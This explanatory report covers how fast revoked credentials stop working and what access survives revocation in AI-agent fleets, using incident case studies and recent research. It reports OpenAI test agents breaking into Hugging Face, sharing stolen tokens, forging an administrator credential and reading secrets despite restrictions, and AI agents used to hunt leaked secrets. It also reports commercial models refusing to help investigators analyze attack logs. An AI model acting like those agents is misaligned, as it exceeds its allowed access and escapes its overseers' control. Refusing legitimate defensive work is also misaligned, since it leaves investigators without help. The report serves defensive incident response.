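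A use limit has little advantage for agents this slow. An agent that sends two requests a second takes 25 seconds to reach a limit of fifty uses, while a notice that arrived within five seconds would stop it after ten requests. The use limit stops an agent sooner than the notice only if the agent sends more than ten requests a second. For agents faster than about ten requests a second, Parakhin advises against credentials limited only by time.

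Some attackers work much faster than that. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 accounts by a group that used ARTEX, an openly available program in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. At its peak, the group made 2,900 failed sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, a thief could send about 240 requests in five seconds and 174,000 in an hour. An intruder with a stolen token might not be able to sustain that pace, however, because stealing records is more complex than guessing passwords and many services limit how often one client can send requests.

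Faster revocation also changes which organizations' agents send most of the remaining requests. Suppose 990 of the fleet's customers revoke their agents' access and ten do nothing for an hour. If the 990 organizations' agents hold one-hour tokens, they can send up to 7.1 million more requests, about a hundred times as many as the 72,000 from the other ten. If their credentials stop working in five seconds, they send only 9,900, and most of the remaining requests come from the ten that did nothing. Shortening the delay therefore helps a great deal until it is down to seconds, after which it helps more to reach the organizations that have not responded.

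### The five-minute intrusion

The faster an intruder can do harm, the shorter the revocation window needs to be. On November 5, 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* disclosed attacks in which AI agents searched GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, one agent found a leaked client secret in public code and used it to sign in to Microsoft Entra as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it began copying data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a service in which companies store passwords and keys.

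Some of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent used the right version and succeeded without human help.

This was a single case, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that five minutes is not an average for the attacks Microsoft examined. Accounts differ on which software was used, though this does not affect the timing. Help Net Security's article, which presents the view of GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, attributes the intrusion to ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports a broader finding from the company's annual threat report of October 2026, that AI had shortened the search for credentials and the theft of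 data after a break-in from days to minutes.

Even in the shortest window that Aikido measured for an older Google key, a thief who started a similar five-minute sequence when the owner deleted the key could have reached the data with almost three minutes to spare. In a window of median length, he could have completed the sequence three times. The comparison is rough, because the intrusion involved a Microsoft credential and Google's servers would have refused some of the thief's requests. But an agent that can diagnose and correct a failed request in half a minute is unlikely to stop after a few refusals.

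A five-second window would have left no time for the sequence. One minute is harder to judge because the five minutes included the search for the secret, which a thief who already has a key can skip. The five minutes also ended when the copying began, so a revocation that took effect during the copying could still have protected some of the data.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes that every leaked credential be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found." Google's service account keys could meet this target if their owner deleted them within 55 seconds of finding the leak. Newer Gemini keys take the whole minute to stop working after deletion. Older API keys miss the target by 7 to 22 minutes if "dead" means that every server refuses them, although a key that half the servers still accept could perhaps count as "dying." A strict standard would have to set a deadline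 for the last accepted request.

Another intrusion shows how much an attacker can destroy with relatively few requests. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who took over two programs' accounts in a company's Azure systems. The attacker used one account to explore the systems for about 15.5 hours and the other to make more than 150 attempts in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. The main part of the destruction lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded.

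This attacker made about one attempt every four seconds, which is much slower than an agent in the invented fleet. A revocation at the start of the seven minutes would have prevented nearly all the deletions if it took effect in five seconds, and would have allowed about 15 attempts if it took a minute. If it took as long as the median for an older Google key, the attacker could have finished. A limit of 50 uses per token might not have helped much either. Microsoft found four tokens that the attacker used for deletions, and if the attacker had held all four when the owner revoked access, they would have allowed up to 200 more requests.

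The company had much more time to respond to the exploration. If the exploration came before the destruction, as its purpose suggests, the company could have revoked both accounts' access at almost any point in those 15.5 hours, and even a 23-minute delay would have done no harm.

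## How long past revocations took from first misuse to cutoff

A service keeps accepting a stolen token until someone tells it to stop. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, people ordered revocation between a few hours and several weeks after the first misuse of a credential. This human delay includes noticing the problem, working out which credentials it affects and deciding what to do. The revocation window is the technical delay that follows the order.

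### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the tokens, which Drift used to reach customers' databases, email and other services. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices, traces the theft to an intruder who had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. Mandiant, a security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5.

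The known misuse of the tokens began much later than the break-in. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the intruder exported Salesforce data from about August 8 until at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft detected a problem in Drift and worked with Salesforce to revoke every access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce. More than 700 organizations were affected, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

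Once Salesloft noticed the problem, the revocation was quick, covered all tokens of one kind, and didn't depend on any customer. One customer, Workday, learned of the problem only on August 23 and then disconnected Drift. If each customer had been responsible for revoking its own tokens, Workday's would have worked for at least three more days. But the central revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last known theft, so the intruder may already have taken everything they wanted.

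Salesloft's first notice prematurely asked customers' administrators to log in to Salesforce and reconnect Drift. By Mandiant's dates, the intrusion continued for another 16 days, so customers who reconnected it gave new tokens to a system that the intruder might still have been able to enter. It is unclear whether the intruder took any of those tokens. Salesloft said in the days after the notice that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity.

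The company also misjudged which tokens it had lost. On August 26 it announced that the incident had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google Workspace, Google's email and office software. He had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens 19 days after their first known misuse and eight days after Salesforce cut off Drift. It also disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token that Drift stored as potentially compromised.

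### Why cutting off Salesforce left other connections open

Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens for all its customers because it had issued them, but it could not revoke tokens issued by Google. By the end of August it had also disconnected Drift from Slack, a messaging service, and Pardot, a marketing tool, which it could do because it owns both.

Salesloft was in a better position, because Drift was a registered client of every issuer. It later replaced all the client keys it managed centrally, which it said invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It announced this along with its decision to take Drift offline on September 5. Salesloft therefore had the technical means to revoke the OAuth tokens everywhere all along, but used them late because it did not yet know how much the intruder had taken.

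There was a case for revoking all the tokens sooner. They all came from Drift's systems, so the theft of one group was good evidence that the intruder could have taken the rest. A mistaken revocation would also have done fairly little harm. Salesloft's instructions for reconnecting Salesforce had four steps, and the connection was expected to appear in about a minute. Customers with many connections would have had more work, but under the threshold calculation, a modest probability of theft would still have justified revocation. But investigators knew less in August than outsiders know now, and at first they may have found traces of misuse only in Salesforce.

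Some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys they had created themselves, which were harder to cut off. Salesloft told these customers to revoke the old key at each provider, create a new one and enter it in Drift. When it took Drift offline, it again advised them to revoke the old keys. These keys therefore had no common cutoff date. Some may have stopped working in August, and others may have stayed active long after Drift came back online on September 16.

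In hindsight, Salesforce disconnected more than it needed to. As a precaution, it cut off Salesloft's main sales platform as well as Drift, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in the main platform. Customers' records stopped synchronizing, and some automated sales tasks stopped running. Mandiant later confirmed that the platform was technically separate from Drift. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Salesforce then restored the platform's connection but kept Drift disabled. Salesloft's own AI agents had worked throughout the disconnection, using data they had already received from Salesforce.

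### OpenCode, October 2026

OpenCode is an open-source programming agent. Its Console service lets a team share access to AI models by storing the team's API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers. On October 17, 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken into an old system the night before and might have obtained some of these keys. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as saying the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. The number of affected organizations is unknown, because OpenCode's published figure of about 13 million monthly users covers the whole product, not just Console.

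OpenCode connected the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack." Distillation is training one model on another's answers, and stolen keys would let an attacker collect those answers at other people's expense.

OpenCode warned its customers much sooner than Salesloft did, but the warning did not disable any keys. Customers had to find every key that any colleague had stored in Console, replace it in all their programs and delete the old one at the provider. OpenCode emailed the affected users on a Saturday morning. An administrator who first read the message on Monday would have left her keys active for two more days, even if every provider stopped accepting deleted keys within seconds.

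Safeguard, a software security company, recommended the usual rotation order, in which customers put new keys in place before revoking the old ones. This leaves a stolen key active for a while, a risk a company might accept if the key has a low spending limit and gives access only to a model. It would be a poor choice for a key that can read customer records.

OpenCode also notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had issued the keys and could have disabled them centrally if they knew which ones OpenCode had lost. It is unclear whether they did. Some of the keys may also have served applications unrelated to OpenCode, so disabling them centrally was riskier than revoking Drift's tokens, which worked only for Drift.

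### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

Context.ai sold an AI workspace whose agents could act in users' other applications, including Google Workspace. Vercel, which hosts websites and software, was not a Context.ai customer, but one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted every permission the product asked for. This gave Context.ai a token that worked in Vercel's Google Workspace.

Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 security breach* (2026) dates the start of the breach to February, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro (2026) first dated the compromise to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026, which cut its estimate of the time to disclosure from 22 months to about two.

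Context.ai found the intruder in its systems in March. According to its *Security Update* (2026), it hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the systems behind the workspace. It did not learn until April 19, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. By then the intruder had held the tokens for at least 19 days, and possibly much longer.

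Shutting down the workspace stopped Context.ai's agents but did not invalidate the tokens the intruder had copied. Securonix reports that Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its online store on March 27, but this doesn't by itself revoke users' approvals. A vendor closing a product after a break-in should therefore ask every issuer to revoke the product's tokens before it deletes the records that show which tokens exist.

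The intruder used one token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached Vercel's systems and its customers' stored secrets. Vercel (2026) published a warning on April 19 and asked Workspace administrators elsewhere to check for the Context.ai application, whose compromise may have affected hundreds of users in many organizations. It also told customers to replace any keys and passwords the intruder might have read. In the following days, it found a few more affected accounts.

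In their statements, neither company said when the intruder first used the token or when the token stopped working. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned him of a leaked API key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement. This may have been an earlier sign of trouble, but Trend Micro noted that the report came from a single source. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 180 days after announcing it. This period covers all of Vercel's repairs, so it doesn't measure how long any one credential remained valid.

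### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents were acting against their owner's wishes, but the credentials they used at Hugging Face belonged to other people, so Hugging Face could respond as it would to a person who had stolen them.

The times below are in UTC. Most come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

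| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for an internal software service that they had misused |
| July 8, 00:06 | The agents reached the internet again |
| July 9, 18:14 | They found a leaked credential for a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used it within 45 minutes |
| July 10, 09:41 | They shared 14 working Hugging Face user tokens with one another |
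| July 11, 05:04 | They shared credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last action by the agents that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
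| July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them |

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On June 27 an alert led its staff to the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop them. Eight days later, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI let cyber tests resume on July 7. The agents were back on the internet soon after midnight. Revocation had removed one means of access, but the agents were still running, with the same tasks and tendency to get around restrictions.

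Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give the hour when the company cut off the agents. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's later reconstruction, covers about 17,600 actions and ends on July 13. If the agents lost access then, they had been able to use production credentials for about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the revocation on July 16, so they had access for at most about five days. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always done so.

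Hugging Face revoked the credentials without knowing which model was behind the agents or who was running them. It used AI to search the attack logs and list the credentials the agents had touched, which it says took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to analyze the logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

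OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it acted later. By July 13, the agents had forged an administrator credential for OpenAI's internal software service. The alert that prompted the response came six days later, and the first attempt to stop the tests came five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, the agents read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials. At 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

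*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk by OpenAI, says that OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on July 19. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke the Hugging Face credentials it had found and was told that they "were already revoked." OpenAI's report says only that Hugging Face had already replaced "two of the credentials." This overlap helped both companies see that they were investigating the same attack, but it does not establish that Hugging Face had revoked every credential the agents had obtained.

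Besides the account at Organization 1 and the 14 user tokens, the agents had an API key for a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. From Hugging Face they took database and cloud credentials, keys for its source code and private network, tokens for its messaging system and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face could replace its own credentials, but the outside API keys had to be revoked at the services that issued them. Hugging Face also advised all its users to replace their access tokens, so some of the work fell to people who might never have heard of the attack.

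Anyone could have found some of the leaked tokens before the agents did. According to OpenAI's report, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user token as early as May 13, and others used several more on May 26. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July break-in. Still, if someone had searched for exposed tokens and revoked them in May, the agents would have had fewer to use in July.

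### Human and technical delay

Public accounts usually give the day of the revocation but not the time of the last accepted request, so the time a credential keeps working after revocation has to be estimated from tests. Even the 23 minutes that Aikido measured for the slowest Google key would add only about 0.1% to the 12 days between the first misuse of Drift's Salesforce tokens and their revocation. A token that stayed valid for 12 hours after revocation would add about 4%. The hypothetical fleet would send about 2.1 billion requests in 12 days, roughly 750 times as many as in 23 minutes.

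This comparison favors spending money on detection and on quickly working out which credentials an intruder could have reached. Fast revocation is still important, though. The human delay in the Drift case was long mainly because nobody had noticed the theft. If a developer found dangerous aims in its model before the agents did any harm, the human delay could be short, and the length of the revocation window would matter much more.

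The sample may also be misleading. Companies are more likely to disclose incidents that lasted long enough to harm customers, and thefts stopped within minutes rarely make the news. Thefts that nobody has noticed are also missing, and their delays are longer than any in the sample.

Nobody in the four cases deliberately revoked the credentials of every agent built on one model. OpenAI's shutdown of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack came closest. By July 23, staff had reported stopping all work with that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running and shut it down. That was ten days after the alert, inside a single company that controlled both the model and the computers. The incident therefore offers little guidance on how long the same task would take in 1,000 organizations, how many of them would respond, or what agents would do if they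 lost credentials their owners had given them for useful work.

| Credentials | First known misuse | Detection | Who revoked them, and when | Human delay | Technical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | August 8, 2025 | August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce, August 20 | 12 days | Not reported |
| Drift's Google Workspace tokens | August 9, 2025 | Confirmed August 28 | Google, announced August 28 | About 19 days | Not reported |
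| API keys that customers had given Drift | Unknown | Salesloft advised replacing them from late August 2025 | Each customer, on different dates | Different for each customer | Depends on the service |
| Model keys stored in OpenCode Console | Possibly October 16, 2026 | By October 17 | Each customer, after OpenCode's warning | Less than a day until the warning, then each customer's own delay | Up to 23 minutes for older Google keys in Aikido's tests |
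| Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens | Unknown, before April 19, 2026 | Break-in found in March, token theft recognized April 19 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 19 days from theft to recognition | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's production credentials | July 11, 2026 | By July 16 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | About 2.5 to 5 days | Not reported |
| Credentials for OpenAI's internal systems | By July 13, 2026 | July 19 | OpenAI, from July 19 | At least 6 days, including up to 5.5 hours after the alert | Not reported |

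## What access survives, and how to check for it

The cutoff times in these incidents cover only the credentials that responders knew about and revoked. An agent or a thief may still have access that nobody has listed, and some of it needs no valid credential.

### Four kinds of survivor

Copies of one credential are the easiest to deal with. If a thief has saved the wholesale company's database key on 50 computers, all 50 copies stop working once every server enforces the revocation, and nobody has to find them. Deleting a copy does not revoke the credential. Developers who notice a key in their code often delete the line, but Git, the usual software for tracking changes to code, keeps every earlier version. Help Net Security describes a test in which GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository. Whenever an AI agent investigated the repository, it found eight of them,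 including one that had been deleted in the change right after it was added.

Revoking the agent's credentials does not affect other secrets it has read. Suppose a colleague emailed the sales manager the password for a supplier's ordering site. The agent could read that email, and the password still works after the mailbox tokens stop working. Log files, shared folders and exported customer records can contain such secrets too.

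Derived credentials may keep working after their source is gone. For example, access tokens still work after someone deletes the service account key used to obtain them. Similarly, if a program used its administrator rights to create a user account, that account can remain after the program loses those rights.

A service may also have accepted work from the agent before the revocation. An order in a queue, a report scheduled for Monday or a task handed to another company's agent can still go ahead if the system that carries it out doesn't check the credential again.

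Secrets found in old files have a good chance of working, because people often never revoke them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports a retest of leaked secrets that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so only about one in twelve of those working in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, and its sample probably includes keys to abandoned projects that nobody has a reason to revoke. The figures measure how often people leave leaked secrets active, so they don't show how often a serious attempt at revocation fails.

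### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

On October 18, 2023, an intruder in Okta's systems obtained a set of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies. Cloudflare made a serious attempt to replace them all. According to the company's own report, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, it missed one access token and three service accounts out of thousands. Those four made up at most 0.2% of the total.

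Staff had left the four credentials alone because they mistakenly believed that nobody used them. This would have been a poor reason even if they had been right. Revoking an unused credential interrupts no work, so under the threshold calculation a very small chance of misuse is enough to justify it.

The intruders began trying the credentials on November 14, almost four weeks after the theft. The next day they used the token and one of the service accounts to enter the systems that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. On November 16 they created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would have kept working even if Cloudflare had removed the service account. On November 22 they installed remote-control software on the server.

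An automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 UTC on November 23. The team disabled the service account at 16:35 and found and disabled the new user account 48 minutes later. But the intruders' last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after the first cutoff, and Cloudflare removed the remote-control software at 11:59. No issuer could have revoked that software because it wasn't a credential, so responders have to look for installed programs separately.

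Prince and colleagues report that the intruders did not access customer data, and the security firm CrowdStrike independently reviewed the investigation. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion and restarted every machine in its global network with fresh software. The most urgent work lasted until January 5. The company also looked for secrets in the source code that the intruders had copied and replaced those it found.

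### Tracing derived credentials

Responders can find derived credentials quickly only if someone has recorded where they came from. The IETF's *RFC 8693* defines token exchange, in which a program uses one token to obtain another. An agent might exchange a general token for one that works only at a particular database. If the new token is self-contained, the database checks it without referring to the old one. Revoking the old token therefore leaves the new one working unless the issuer has recorded the connection and acts on it.

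Vault, a program for storing and issuing secrets, records which tokens were used to create others. *Tokens*, by Vault's maker HashiCorp, explains that a token created with another token is normally its child, and that revoking a parent also revokes all its descendants. Vault also revokes the temporary secrets it has issued to any of these tokens. If one of those secrets is an access key for Amazon's cloud, Vault deletes the key at Amazon.

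Orphan tokens have no parent, so they survive the revocation of the token used to create them. Companies sometimes want this, for example so that a long-running program doesn't stop when the employee who started it leaves. Vault also has a command that revokes a token but turns its immediate children into orphans. A responder who chose that command by mistake would leave those child tokens active.

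An administrator can still find orphan tokens. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, Vault records which login method each token came from. If an intruder has taken over a company's GitHub accounts, the administrator can revoke every token that came from a GitHub login, along with the temporary secrets obtained with those tokens. Vault can also list a reference number for every active token, which the administrator can use to revoke the token without seeing it.

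HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* notes that Vault's ordinary storage issues no leases, which are Vault's records of temporary secrets. Revoking the agent's token stops it from reading more passwords from this storage, but each password it has already read works until someone changes it at the service that uses it.

Under the *VERA* rule, an agent keeps its authority if another grant still supports it, but a list of current access doesn't show which grants each agent depends on. If a company revokes agent 1's authority, responders can't see from the list whether agent 2 got its access only from agent 1 or also directly from the company. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that such hidden differences multiply quickly. For *N* agents and one permission, at least

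2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different histories can produce identical access today and still require different decisions later. With four agents there are 64 such histories, and with ten there are about 35 trillion.

An exact record needs only one bit for each possible grant, or about 125 kilobytes for one permission among 1,000 agents. It is harder to record every grant when someone makes it. Reconstructing the history afterwards with a language model is risky. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with different histories and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both cases correctly. From short extracts of the event history, the models got at most two of 16 pairs right. They got 15 or 16 right when trusted software also supplied the correct decision.

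### Restored and copied agents

Restoring an agent from a backup can bring back authority that people thought they had removed. If a service recognizes an agent by a digital fingerprint of its software, the restored version will have its old fingerprint, and the service may match it to a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose treating every restored agent as a new one, even if its software is identical to the old version. It would receive a new identity and need a new grant, and any budget the old agent had spent would remain spent. If two copies of an agent with a $100 allowance each inherited the full amount, they could spend $200 between them, so Zhu and Wang would divide the original allowance among the copies.

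An offline copy may also miss a revocation and present an old grant weeks later. To catch this, services would have to check before every protected action whether anyone has revoked the authority of any agent the copy descends from. The researchers' prototype made all 32 planned decisions correctly in each of two setups, but it doesn't verify who is calling, so a company would have to add that check before relying on it. Until services work this way, staff who restore an agent should check which credentials the backup contains and which permissions the services still associate with that version.

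### Work that continues after revocation

Work that another system has already accepted can survive even when all the usual signs suggest that an agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that fits the wholesale company. At 10:00 the agent reserves goods in a supplier's system and queues a message telling another program to complete the purchase. At 10:05 staff cancel the agent's task and receive an acknowledgment. They revoke its token and see its process exit. At 10:20 the other program reads the message and buys the goods.

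The cancellation, the revocation and the exit all happened, but the queue had accepted the message at 10:00, and the purchasing program could act on it without the agent's token or the agent's process.

Zhu and Wang want responders to establish root-scoped quiescence before they declare that an agent's authority has ended. This means that nothing can start a new protected action under the root, which is the original grant of authority.

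The company would first retire the grant in a central record. In the example, the record changes from version 7 to version 8 at 10:05. After that, nobody can issue, delegate or extend permissions under version 7, but work that already has permission can continue.

Each service that carries out protected actions then has to install what Zhu and Wang call a fence, a rule that refuses every later action under version 7. If the supplier installs one at 10:06, it refuses the 10:20 purchase. A purchase at 10:05:30 would go through even though the company had already retired the grant, because the supplier had not yet installed its fence. The supplier would have to list that purchase in a receipt so that staff know about it.

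Responders also have to account for messages in transit. The sender may have nothing left to send while the recipient has nothing to process, because the message is still on its way between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require

*S* = *T* = *F*,

where *T* is the set of messages sent under the old grant before its retirement, *S* is the set that the senders report, and *F* is the set for which a recipient or gateway has recorded exactly one outcome. The outcome can be acceptance, refusal or enforced expiry. If a recipient accepts a message, responders must also account for the work that follows. They have to compare identifiers because equal totals could hide one lost message and one duplicate.

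As under the *VERA* rule, work that has another source of authority can continue if someone records the change and the task does not expand. If the purchasing program needs both the orders grant and the complaints grant, it must stop when the company retires either one.

The procedure has three possible results:

- "Quiescent" means that every required service has installed its fence and responders have accounted for all earlier work.
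- "Not quiescent" means that they have found something that can still act, even if other evidence is missing.
- "Indeterminate" means that they have found no live work but cannot rule it out.

An "indeterminate" result does not become "quiescent" just because time passes. If a service cannot list outstanding work, refuse it or show that it has expired, outsiders cannot tell whether a purchase is pending. The wholesale company would probably get an "indeterminate" result today, because few of the services it uses are likely to offer such fences.

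Zhu and Wang tested their software in 17 cases, and all produced the expected result. The late action went ahead in two cases where staff only canceled the task, and in one where they retired the grant but installed no fence. The software refused the action in four cases where staff retired the grant and installed a fence, including a restart and a program that had loaded outdated records. The result was "indeterminate" in both cases with missing evidence. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records.

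The tests ran on local files, with harmless entries in a record standing in for actions, and used no real network service, cloud account or credential. The researchers chose both the cases and the expected results. The tests support the claim that the software follows its design, but can't show how often commercial services leave work unfinished. Zhu and Wang argued from definitions that token revocation and process exit were insufficient, without testing either. Even after a correct "quiescent" result, a completed purchase would still stand and an intruder would still know any password they had learned.

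### What agent frameworks do after a stop command

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested stop commands in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan wrote small programs that recorded whether an action happened while an agent was waiting for approval, or after someone had canceled it or it had timed out. The programs didn't need a language model because they tested the frameworks' own controls.

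All six frameworks failed at least one test. Five could pause an agent before a sensitive action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, the wholesale company's agent might ask the sales manager to approve a refund and at the same time email the customer that the money is coming. If she rejects the refund, the email has already been sent. In some frameworks, an action finished after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout, or happened twice when the agent resumed.

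In live tests with language models, actions went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model proposed the risky combination of actions. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. The small programs show that the fault exists, but not how often a company's own agents would trigger it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before it reaches the outside world. It blocked all the failures he measured, but this holds only if no action can bypass it. Khan has a stake in the result because he developed SoundGate, though he has prepared his code and test records for others to check.

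These tests concern stopping an agent's work, not revoking its credentials. If the mail provider already refuses the agent's tokens, any leftover attempt to send email will fail whatever the framework does. But while the tokens still work, a message that the task has stopped is weak evidence that no more email will go out.

### Proof that a revocation has worked

A service can also receive a revocation notice and never enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied agents whose requests pass through gateways that remember earlier permissions. They divide revocation into six stages, from C0 to C5:

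| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on the list has started refusing the credential and issued a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a fixed observation period |

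Revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has enforced it and nobody has observed a forbidden action:

complete = C0 and C4 and C5.

In the main experiment, two receiving systems each controlled four gateways. Both systems acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, but the researchers blocked one system's connection to its gateways. Of the 225 requests in total, 112 were assigned to those four gateways, which accepted all of them. Each request created a file or a database record. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second installation. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every request.

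The 50% failure rate doesn't measure how often revocation fails in ordinary systems, because the researchers chose which gateways to cut off. The useful finding is that the issuer could not have told this failure from success by looking at acknowledgments. Waiting would not have helped either, since the notice would not have reached the gateways until someone repaired the connection.

In another experiment, an agent could choose its next step after each refusal or success. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 of its later requests. When the revocation notice was stuck, the agent sent 344 more, and 145 of them changed files or records.

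Liu and colleagues require independent evidence for C5. A gateway might report that it refused an action that had gone ahead, so they inspected the files and database records directly. Their verdict applies only to the gateways, requests and period they listed beforehand, so a gateway missing from the list could still accept the credential.

### Checks for responders

Most companies can't yet produce the full proof that these papers describe, but they can check for each kind of access that survives revocation. The checks below are for an organization's own systems, or for services that have agreed to be checked.

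| Possible survivor | Check | Evidence that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a revoked credential | Make a harmless test request with it, from several locations where possible | Every service refuses it, including after the longest known delay |
| Other secrets | Search the mail, files, logs and code that the agent or thief could read | The owner has revoked every secret found there |
| Derived credentials | Search for keys, accounts, tokens and permissions created since the first suspicious activity | Staff have traced each one to a legitimate request or revoked it |
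| Accepted work | List queues, schedules, reservations and tasks handed to other agents | Each item has finished, or the service has refused it or let it expire |
| Restored or copied agents | Compare running copies and backups with the list of approved agents | No old version has a working credential or permission |

GitGuardian (2026) reports that issuers provide no validity test for about 46% of critical secrets. For these, responders have to rely on the issuer's records and on logs of recent use, and should replace any secret they are still unsure about.

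Checking for completed actions is as important as checking that test requests fail. At the wholesale company, staff would also look for changed records in the customer database and sent messages in the mail system. They need to keep looking long enough to catch scheduled work. A day without activity is little evidence that a job set to run on the first of the month has stopped, so they should find the schedule and delete the job.

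It would also help if every organization reported "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to whoever coordinates the response. If organizations could report only success or failure, an administrator who had revoked three credentials and checked nothing else would probably report success.

### Fifteen survivors in the invented fleet

Suppose responders revoke 99.5% of the fleet's 3,000 credentials and miss 15. If each missed credential belongs to a different organization, 15 organizations still have an agent with some access. An agent that can use its missed credential for all its work sends 7,200 requests an hour, so the 15 agents together send up to 108,000 an hour. In less than three days, they could send more requests than the whole fleet could send in one hour.

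The missed credentials would probably be keys, since the mail providers can block the product centrally. A key that can create new accounts is more dangerous than ten that can only read a price list, so the coordinator needs to know what each surviving key can do.

If responders are searching for 3,000 credentials and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being missed, the probability of finding them all is 0.995^3,000, or about one in three million. To have an even chance, they would have to miss no more than about one credential in 4,300 on average. They should therefore expect some credentials to survive and plan a second search.

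Spot checks are a weak substitute for that search. If the 15 missed credentials were on the list and an auditor tested 100 of the 3,000 at random, she would have a 60% chance of finding none of them. If they were never on the list, she couldn't find them by testing any number of its entries.

Comparing two separately compiled lists can give a rough estimate of how many credentials are missing from both. Suppose the vendor and the issuers together list 2,850 credentials, the customers list 2,700, and 2,565 appear on both lists. The customers found 90% of the credentials on the first list. If they found the same share of all credentials, the total is 2,700 / 0.9 = 3,000. The two lists together contain 2,985 different credentials, which leaves 15 that neither side found.

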